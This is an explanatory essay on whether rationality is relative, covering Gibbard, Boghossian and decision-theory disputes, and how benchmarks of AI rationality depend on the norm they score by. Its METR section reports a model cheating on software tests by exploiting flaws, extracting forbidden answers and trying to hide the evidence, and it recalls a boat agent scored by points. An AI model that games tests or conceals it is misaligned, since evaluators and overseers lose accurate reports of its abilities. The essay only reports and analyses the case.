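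This gives the engineers something to disagree about even if they agree on every fact. Unlike a relativist, a causal decision theorist who accepts Gibbard's account doesn't have to add "but one-boxing is right by your norms" as a concession. Her norms apply to everyone in the system's position, including people who reject them, so she will say that one-boxers are simply wrong. Gibbard, who helped develop causal decision theory, could say this too.

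Realists will object that this only imitates objectivity. If no fact makes the causal norms correct, the two engineers can criticise each other forever without either having missed anything. Gibbard could reply that we do the same when we argue about what to do, and that we usually keep arguing even though nobody has found a fact that settles the matter.

### Boghossian's objections

Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) argues against relativism about which beliefs are justified, and most of its arguments carry over to decisions. His main example is the dispute between Galileo, who relied on his telescope to learn about the heavens, and Cardinal Bellarmine, who relied on Scripture. A relativist says that the only facts about justification are facts about what each system of norms permits, and that no system is more correct than another. On this view, when Galileo says that his belief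 is justified, we should understand him to mean that it is justified according to the system he accepts.

The oldest objection is that relativism refutes itself. If a relativist claims it is absolutely true that everything is relative, she contradicts herself. If she claims only that it is true for her, the rest of us can ignore it. Boghossian doesn't think this objection works as it stands, because relativism might be true relative to a theory that the relativist's opponents also accept, or one that everyone would do well to accept. In that case they couldn't ignore it.

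His own argument against relativism about all facts is a regress. Suppose "there were dinosaurs" is true only according to some theory. If it is an absolute fact that the theory includes dinosaurs, then there is at least one absolute fact. If it is not, then it is true only according to some theory, and that claim needs its own "according to", without end. Nobody can grasp, let alone mean, the infinitely long claim that results. So the relativist can't say what is relative to what without accepting some absolute facts.

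Someone who is a relativist only about rationality can avoid this problem. She can accept as an absolute fact that causal decision theory permits two-boxing and evidential decision theory forbids it, while denying only that there is a further fact about which theory is correct.

Boghossian has two more objections to her view. The first is that "causal decision theory permits two-boxing" is not a recommendation. An evidential decision theorist can agree with it, just as an atheist can agree that the Bible forbids theft. If calling a decision rational means only that a particular theory permits it, then calling it rational is no longer a way of endorsing it.

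The second concerns what the systems contain. A system of norms seems to consist of general claims, such as "if option A causes better results than option B, it is irrational to choose B". These are the same kind of claim as the particular verdicts. If the relativist thinks no such claim is true absolutely, she must think her own system consists of claims that aren't true, and it is puzzling why she should care what follows from them. She could say they are true relative to a further system, but then the regress starts again.

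Relativists have two good replies. First, they can treat norms as instructions instead of claims. "Choose the option with the best effects" isn't true or false, so nobody can object that it is untrue, and a person can follow it wholeheartedly. This brings relativism close to Gibbard's view, but it leaves open why a verdict based on my instructions should matter to someone who follows different ones. Second, they can appeal to assessment sensitivity, the view that "two-boxing is rational" doesn't mention any system of norms, but its truth depends on the standards of whoever evaluates it. An assessor who uses causal standards can then assert the verdict without qualification. She still has to accept that her colleague's opposite verdict is equally true by his standards, and it is unclear how firmly she can hold her view while admitting this.

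So Boghossian's arguments are strong against relativism about everything but much less decisive against relativism about norms. They do show that a relativist about norms must either weaken her verdicts or explain why she stands by them.

### Realism about rationality

AI safety researchers have had their own version of this dispute, partly because some of them hoped that a theory of ideal rationality would help them predict very capable systems. In 2018, Richard Ngo named this outlook "realism about rationality" and criticised it. He suspected that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can write a simple equation for momentum, but fitness depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings, so biologists have no such equation for it even though they can't do without the concept. Ngo therefore doubted that there is an ideal decision theory,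 or an objectively correct degree of confidence for given evidence. He later said that he had come to endorse something close to the view he had criticised.

Garfinkel used the word "realism" differently, for the view that there are facts about what we should do or think. Such facts could exist even if no simple theory described them, just as there are facts about how fit a gazelle is although fitness is messy. A decision theory could also have a simple formula without any fact making it the right one to follow.

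Garfinkel thought that many people in this community called themselves anti-realists without accepting the consequences. If there are no facts about what anyone should do, then no decision theory is correct, and an anti-realist arguing about which one is correct seems like an atheist enthusiastically following debates about which god is real. Some writers also reject all "shoulds" and then advise readers to just do what they want, which doesn't follow, because if nothing is correct, doing what you want isn't correct either.

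Derek Parfit objected to defining "should" in purely factual terms, and Garfinkel illustrates the objection with the case of a dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain. The man can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The pleasure and the torture cancel out on average, so the lollipop gives the offer a slightly positive expected value. One theorist says that the man should accept, and another, who believes in avoiding risk, says that he shouldn't. If "should" just means "maximises expected satisfaction", the first theorist has stated a tautology and the second has contradicted himself, yet their disagreement seems real.

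*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post, accepts the conclusion that Garfinkel found uncomfortable. It compares arguments about decision theories to arguments about the best programming language, which nobody settles the way chemists settle the structure of a molecule like benzene. The comparison fits a designer with a definite purpose, who can ask which algorithm would earn the most in a particular world, but it fits the dying man less well because he is still asking what his purpose gives him reason to do.

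*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) examines several possible meanings of a slogan popular in the same community, that we should follow whichever norms "win". One is avoiding strategies that are certain to leave you worse off, but this rules out very little. Another is performing well in the long run, which assumes that you can keep trying after a disaster. A third is having performed well in the past, but this is relevant only if the future will resemble the past, and we can't establish that from past performance without circular reasoning.

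They conclude that everyone must also rely on principles that no record of success can justify, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. They don't think this requires realism, and even allow that in some sense "anything goes". But they compare the situation to ethics, where people who doubt there are moral facts still reflect on which principles they find most compelling. On their view, a person can revise her norms for reasons without believing that this brings her closer to a fact. Most decision theorists probably work this way, whatever they think about realism.

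### From "no neutral proof" to "no correct answer"

The lack of a neutral measure doesn't show that neither theory is correct. Someone might think that past flights are no guide to future ones. We can't persuade him with flight records, since he rejects them as evidence, and any other argument for trusting them would probably assume something he also rejects. But it is still either true or false that the next drone will arrive, even if we can't persuade him.

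The comparison isn't perfect. The drone's arrival doesn't depend on anyone's norms, and we can wait and see whether it happens, but nothing that happens after the system opens its boxes will show that it ought to have chosen differently. To conclude that there is no answer because nobody can prove one neutrally, we need a further premise, such as that a norm can be correct only if every reasoner could in principle come to accept it. But a realist will deny this premise, and not all reasoners accept it, so it seems to fail the condition it sets.

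A better candidate is Sharon Street's argument from evolution, which Garfinkel finds very hard to answer. Natural selection shaped our intuitions about what to do according to how well they helped our ancestors reproduce. If there were facts about rationality that had no influence on this process, our intuitions would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. The same worry applies to a language model whose intuitions about Newcomb's problem depend on how its developers scored the games it played. The argument shows only that we couldn't know such facts, not that there are none, but facts we could never know would be no use to an assessor.

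Anti-realists also face a problem, which Garfinkel takes from Parfit. If there are no facts about what we should believe, then it isn't a fact that we should believe anti-realism, however good the arguments for it look. Parfit admitted that this might not refute the view, since an argument could succeed even if it undermined itself.

Relativism also doesn't follow directly from there being no correct theory. Each engineer's verdict might be true by that engineer's own standards, as relativism holds, but both engineers might instead be wrong to call any choice rational, or their remarks might be neither true nor false, as Gibbard might say. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is good evidence that intelligent and well-informed people can apply different norms to the same facts, but much weaker evidence that all of them are correct.

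### Are dominance and avoiding sure loss common ground?

If all sides accepted some of the same norms, an assessor could rely on those and leave the rest open. Dominance looks like the best candidate, but nobody accepts it without conditions. Schwarz's textbook gives the example of a student deciding whether to study, where the possible states are passing and failing. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun if she doesn't study. But it doesn't follow that she shouldn't study, because whether she passes depends on whether she studies.

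Everyone therefore restricts dominance to states that are independent of the choice, but the theories still differ on which kind of independence matters. The contents of the opaque box are *causally* independent of the system's choice, because nothing it does today affects them, but not *evidentially* independent, because its choice is strong evidence about them. All sides accept dominance only where the states are independent in every sense that is relevant to any of the theories. Under functional decision theory, this means the states also can't depend on what copies of the system choose. Many decisions still meet these conditions. For example, if the same drone in the same wind can carry either 90 or 100 doses, at no extra cost or risk, no one will defend sending 90.

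Assessors can disagree even when the boxes are transparent and the system can see that it can take both the $1,000 and the $1 million. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that leaving the $1,000 would be absurd, but functional decision theorists recommend leaving it.

Avoiding a sure loss isn't a neutral test either. In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a seller who offers a customer two boxes at $1 each and lets the customer buy at most one. The day before, the seller predicts what the customer will do and puts $3 in each box she predicts the customer won't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. She always fills at least one box, so at least one has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. A system that follows causal decision theory values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box it buys contains $3 only one time in four, so it loses 25 cents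 on average.

Suppose the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller, who has already made her prediction, offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The system expects that it will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It loses 20 cents for certain, when it could have kept its money by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes.

An evidential decision theorist will say this shows what is wrong with the causal theory. Causal theorists can reply, as Lewis did about the million, that a seller who predicts her customers can arrange in advance for sensible ones to lose. They could also question whether the two days' choices should count as one strategy. Clifton and DiGiovanni mention Brian Hedden's *time-slice* view of rationality, which in effect treats an agent at different times as different decision makers, none of whom has a duty to protect the others from loss. On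 that view, the system made no mistake on Monday, because paying 20 cents was the cheapest way to stop Tuesday's system from buying a box.

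## How tests of AI rationality depend on the norm they use

A test of rationality needs a rule for marking the answers, so anyone who writes one has to settle disputes like these before collecting any data. People who read the score often don't know what that rule was.

Two engineers who put the same language model in charge of dispatch may report different scores because they used different norms. If the drone's chance of success is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, an engineer who goes by the midpoint marks choosing the road as a mistake, and one who goes by the worst case marks it as correct. They may also have tested different systems, if only one of them let the model look up flight records. Or the difference may be measurement noise. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that picks the drone seven times in ten on average might pick it in nine of ten trials for one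 engineer and five of ten for the other. Small changes to the *prompt*, the text a model receives, can also change the result.

Only a difference in norms bears directly on whether rationality is relative. If the engineers tested different systems, both scores can be correct without disagreement. If the scores differ because of random noise, more testing will shrink the gap.

| Test | Norm | Who chose it | A defensible alternative |
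|---|---|---|---|
| Budget choices | Choices fit some utility function | Economists | Also require the same choices however the prices are worded |
| Forced choices between pairs | Preferences are complete and transitive | AI researchers, following decision theory | Let some pairs stay unranked |
| The Linda problem | Probability theory | Psychologists | Answer the question the speaker probably meant |
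| METR's time horizon | Finish the task without cheating | METR | Count whatever the scoring program accepts |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | Solve the games in few actions | The benchmark's makers | Little dispute about the norm, but much about which system to score |

### Spending 100 points

Economists can test whether a person's choices are coherent without judging what she should want. They give her a budget, vary the prices, and check whether a single utility function could explain everything she buys. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

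In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. One version used meat and tomatoes. The other three used two risky assets, money now and money in a month, and money for the model and money for a stranger. The researchers scored the choices in batches of 25 and collected 100 batches for each version.

Their norm was the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. A buyer who picks basket x when she could have afforded basket y reveals that she likes x at least as much as y, and we can link such comparisons into chains. If a chain ranks x at least as high as y, she violates the axiom if she picks y when x would have cost less.

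Suppose meat costs 2 points and tomatoes cost 1, and she spends her whole budget of 100 points on 50 units of meat. The next day the prices swap, and she spends another 100 points on 50 tomatoes. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only 50 points. If she always likes having more of both goods, no utility function can explain both purchases. Economists score such inconsistencies by how far they must shrink the budget in their comparisons before the contradiction disappears. Here they must halve it, so she scores 0.5, while a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1.

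GPT-3.5 averaged at least 0.997 in all four versions, while Americans who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random broke the axiom.

Chen and colleagues then reworded the prices, telling the model how many points one unit would cost instead of how many units one point would buy. The budgets were the same, but the model's average score fell to about 0.9 in three versions of the task and to 0.698 in the version where it divided money with a stranger. Its scores also fell, to between 0.780 and 0.908, when it had to pick from 11 listed options. People's scores fell too, but less.

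Judged by the same axiom, GPT-3.5 was nearly rational under one wording and clearly not rational under another. *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that any rational agent must meet, one of which is that irrelevant context should not influence it. A model that satisfied the axiom perfectly under both wordings would still fail this condition if it bought different things under each. Few people would defend a buyer whose purchases depend on how the shop prints its price labels, so this case gives little support to relativism about rationality.

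Whether the effect of wording is noise depends on what we want to know. To estimate how much the model likes tomatoes, we could average over many wordings. But repeating the question in the same words won't remove the effect, and for someone who has to rely on the model, the effect is a fault in the system.

The axiom is also lenient, since a buyer who always spends everything on tomatoes, whatever they cost, satisfies it. Chen and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the model bought relatively less of a good as its price rose. It nearly always did under the original wording, but when it divided money with a stranger under the new wording, it tended to do the opposite.

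### *Utility Engineering* and the forced choice

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied a coherence norm on a much larger scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each.

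They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies at random around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ:

P(picks x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ turns the gap between the means into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root in the denominator gives about 84%.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", including some that nobody intended. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

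The researchers' norm is that preferences should be complete and transitive. They prefer to call such preferences "coherent", though they note that decision theorists sometimes call them "rational". The test can detect cycles, but it can't show directly that a preference is incomplete, because a model that can't rank two outcomes still has to name one. The researchers therefore used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness.

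Models without a clear preference between two options often pick the same letter when the options are swapped. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked A in either order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and average over the two orders to get a 50% preference. They have some evidence for this interpretation, since averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other answers, and GPT-4o consistently took the money when it was $10,000 and the car when the money was only $1,000.

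But a model with a preferential gap, like a person who can't rank a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, could give the same answers. Raising the $3,000 to $3,100 could distinguish a gap from indifference. An indifferent model should then take the money in both orders, while a model with a gap might keep picking A. A jump to $10,000 is too large to reveal the difference.

The question's wording is another weakness, because it describes the options as observations about the state of the world. A model might reasonably treat "you save a child" as something it would value, or treat a report that somebody saved a child as ordinary news. In the second case, it would be ranking news reports, and its ranking would not show which outcomes it would sacrifice for others.

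In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing between the options. When the models compared abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Some small Mistral models also gave neutral answers in nearly all the concrete dilemmas, while Llama models mostly chose an option.

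Two defensible norms conflict here. Another of Jiang and colleagues' conditions is that a rational agent can rank its options, so answering "Depends" counts as a failure. Under the unanimity rule for sets of priors, leaving options unranked is correct when nobody can prove that either is better. Two assessors could therefore agree on what a model answered and still reach opposite verdicts about its rationality, if only one of them requires it to rank all its options.

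Not every neutral answer raises this dispute, though. "Equal Preference" ranks the two options as equal, which satisfies completeness. "Depends" may only mean that the question lacks context, since a sensible person asked to choose between truthfulness and privacy would want to know the situation. Mahajan and colleagues combine both answers in their neutrality rates, so those rates don't measure how often models have real gaps in their preferences.

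The option to abstain also affected how consistent the models looked. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of 16 values with the values it favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could abstain on the abstract questions, which removed its weaker preferences from the ranking. When models could also abstain on the dilemmas, many of their correlations fell to zero or below because too few definite choices remained.

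### Noise or inconsistency?

Mazeika and colleagues let each utility vary at random, so their method treats occasional contradictions as noise. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate noise from persistent contradictions. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

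Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for flight A, which costs $350, and at most $300 for flight B, which costs $280. Flight A is worth $50 more to her than its price, and flight B $20 more, so B would need a further $30 discount for her to be indifferent between them. If the model outputs $80 when asked for this discount directly, no single set of values fits all its answers.

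One such mismatch could be chance, so the researchers repeated each question and split every answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utilities + persistent discrepancy + random error

Repeating the questions averages out random error but doesn't remove the discrepancy between answers to different kinds of questions. Ford and colleagues found large persistent discrepancies, especially between answers to questions about one item and answers to questions about a pair.

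They also had to assume that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price. A coherent person can violate this assumption. For example, a traveller with only $500 might care more about each remaining dollar after paying $400 than after paying $100, so her answers might not fit the formula. This could explain small discrepancies, but it is a poor explanation for large ones when the price is a small part of the person's wealth.

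### Preferences that don't guide action

Most people expect a rational agent to have preferences free of cycles and to act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they found coherent rankings. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking.

They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, about what chance would give.

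The models could have written better. When Zhou and Ackerman also urged them to work hard, the resulting texts won 76.8% of the time. A model seems irrational if it prefers an outcome, believes that a better essay makes that outcome more likely, and still holds back effort.

One could reply that the models never believed in the sponsor. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no cause attached, so the models did respond to some of the promised outcomes. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models may have reacted to the wording without considering consequences.

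A simpler explanation is that a model's answers to "Which would you prefer?" don't describe any goal it pursues when writing. If so, the researchers attributed the wrong goals to the models, and the models were not failing to pursue their own. The verdict would then change because the description of the system changes, while the norm stays the same.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, similarly found that preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and economic tasks did not consistently predict how models played three games where each player's interest conflicts with the group's. Preferences estimated from one game helped predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour was not simply erratic.

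Abels and colleagues had to allow for mistakes when they estimated models' preferences from their play. Their formula includes the weight a model gives to later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat its last move, and how often it picks a move at random. A model that takes too much from a shared resource may not care about the other player, or it may care but fail to look beyond the current round. The estimate of its preferences depends on which mistakes the researchers allow for, as it does whenever behaviour is divided into a reward and a planner.

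### Linda and the four cards

Other tests compare a model's answer with one from a textbook. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked students whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer. This is a mistake under probability theory, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

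Gigerenzer and others denied that the students were irrational. In conversation, someone who hears the two options together may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or take "probable" to mean "plausible". In 1988 the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked instead how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description, and the share of people making the mistake fell from 91% to 22%. Gigerenzer also argued that on a *frequentist* view, probabilities apply only to repeated events, so a judgement about one woman can't violate probability theory.

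The objection about wording doesn't challenge the norm. Both sides can accept that Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, and disagree only about which question the students were answering. Frequentism does challenge the norm, but not very effectively in this case. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people which description they would bet on, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Even a frequentist can see that a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does, and sometimes wins when that bet loses.

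A rival norm is easier to defend in Peter Wason's card task. People see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The textbook answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose E and 4. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this choice can be sensible for someone who treats the cards as a sample and wants to learn whether the rule holds in general. If vowels and even numbers are both rare, the 4 is likely to be more informative than the 7. But the rule in the instructions covers only these four cards, so part of the disagreement is again about which task people were doing.

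In experiments published in 2024, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave problems of this kind to seven language models, ten times each. GPT-4 solved the card task 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard never did. One Llama 2 model misidentified K as a vowel, which is a mistake under either norm. The models often gave different answers to the same question, and most of their errors differed from the ones people typically make.

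These models are long out of date, and the Linda problem may appear many times in a newer model's training data, so a right answer now shows less about how the model reasons. Some users might even want the wrong answer. In their survey, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi mention that "rational" can mean making the decision closest to a human's. A psychologist who uses a model in place of human volunteers in a pilot study needs it to make the Linda mistake about as often as they would. Someone who wants probability estimates has a different goal, but both people can accept probability theory.

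Newer tests still contain disputed textbook answers. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, but many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it and would not call every such answer biased. The same study found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded a dilemma, which neither side of the dispute about omissions defends.

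STEER, a 2024 benchmark by Narun Raman and co-authors, leaves part of the choice of norm to its users. It divides economic rationality into 64 elements, from basic arithmetic to strategic reasoning, and the user supplies a rubric for combining the results into a report card. If a model scores 90% on probability and 50% on game theory, a user who weights them equally gives it 70%, while one who needs only probability gives it 90% from the same results. A 2025 successor, STEER-ME, adds 58 elements of reasoning about supply and demand.

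Researchers can also test a model without a fixed correct answer by using the model's own probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would do, then look for the costs that best explain its decisions. Suppose the model puts a patient's probability of infection at 0.3 and recommends treatment. This makes sense only if missing an infection is at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If the model then withholds treatment from a similar patient at 0.4, missing an infection can be at most 1.5 times as bad, so no single ratio explains both choices. The test allows any weighting of the two errors, but it still assumes that a rational agent minimises expected cost.

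### If the model cheats

Task-based tests measure what a system can do, and people often take a high score as a sign that it chooses well. These tests also need a norm, because someone has to define success. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the test software, extracted answers it was not supposed to see, and tried to hide the evidence.

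| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

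The choice also changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

Counting the cheating as success means scoring the model by whatever the program accepts, as OpenAI once scored its boat by points. Under its usual rule, METR scores the model by what the testers wanted. These are different goals, and anyone who chooses the same goal should get the same result from the same runs. Discarding the attempts makes sense because a model that steals an answer has not shown whether it could have found it honestly. But discarding them left METR without data for several of its most informative tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.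 That width is measurement uncertainty, which no choice of norm would reduce. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

### One model in two harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out unfamiliar games by playing them. To play, a model needs a *harness*, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 with the Standard harness, which carries forward the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

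The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Sol had used the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the harness could matter. The two settings kept Sol's reasoning between moves and condensed its older context.

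OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with some technical setup. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. A company choosing software to run through OpenAI's own interface should probably look at the 99.9% result, while a researcher comparing models from several laboratories has good reason to prefer a common setup.

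Neither has to reject the other's norm. Both want the system to solve the games, and both can accept that the model scores 62.7% with one kind of memory and 99.9% with the other. They draw the boundary of the system in different places, just as observers can differ on whether a stick is part of the person holding it.

The boundary can also change whether a single move counts as rational, as it did with the dispatch system's faulty module. Suppose a model discovers that a red door is a trap, the harness deletes the model's reasoning, and the model walks through the door again. The second attempt looks stupid only if we count the deleted reasoning as part of what the system knows, or if the model had a chance to write a note and didn't take it.
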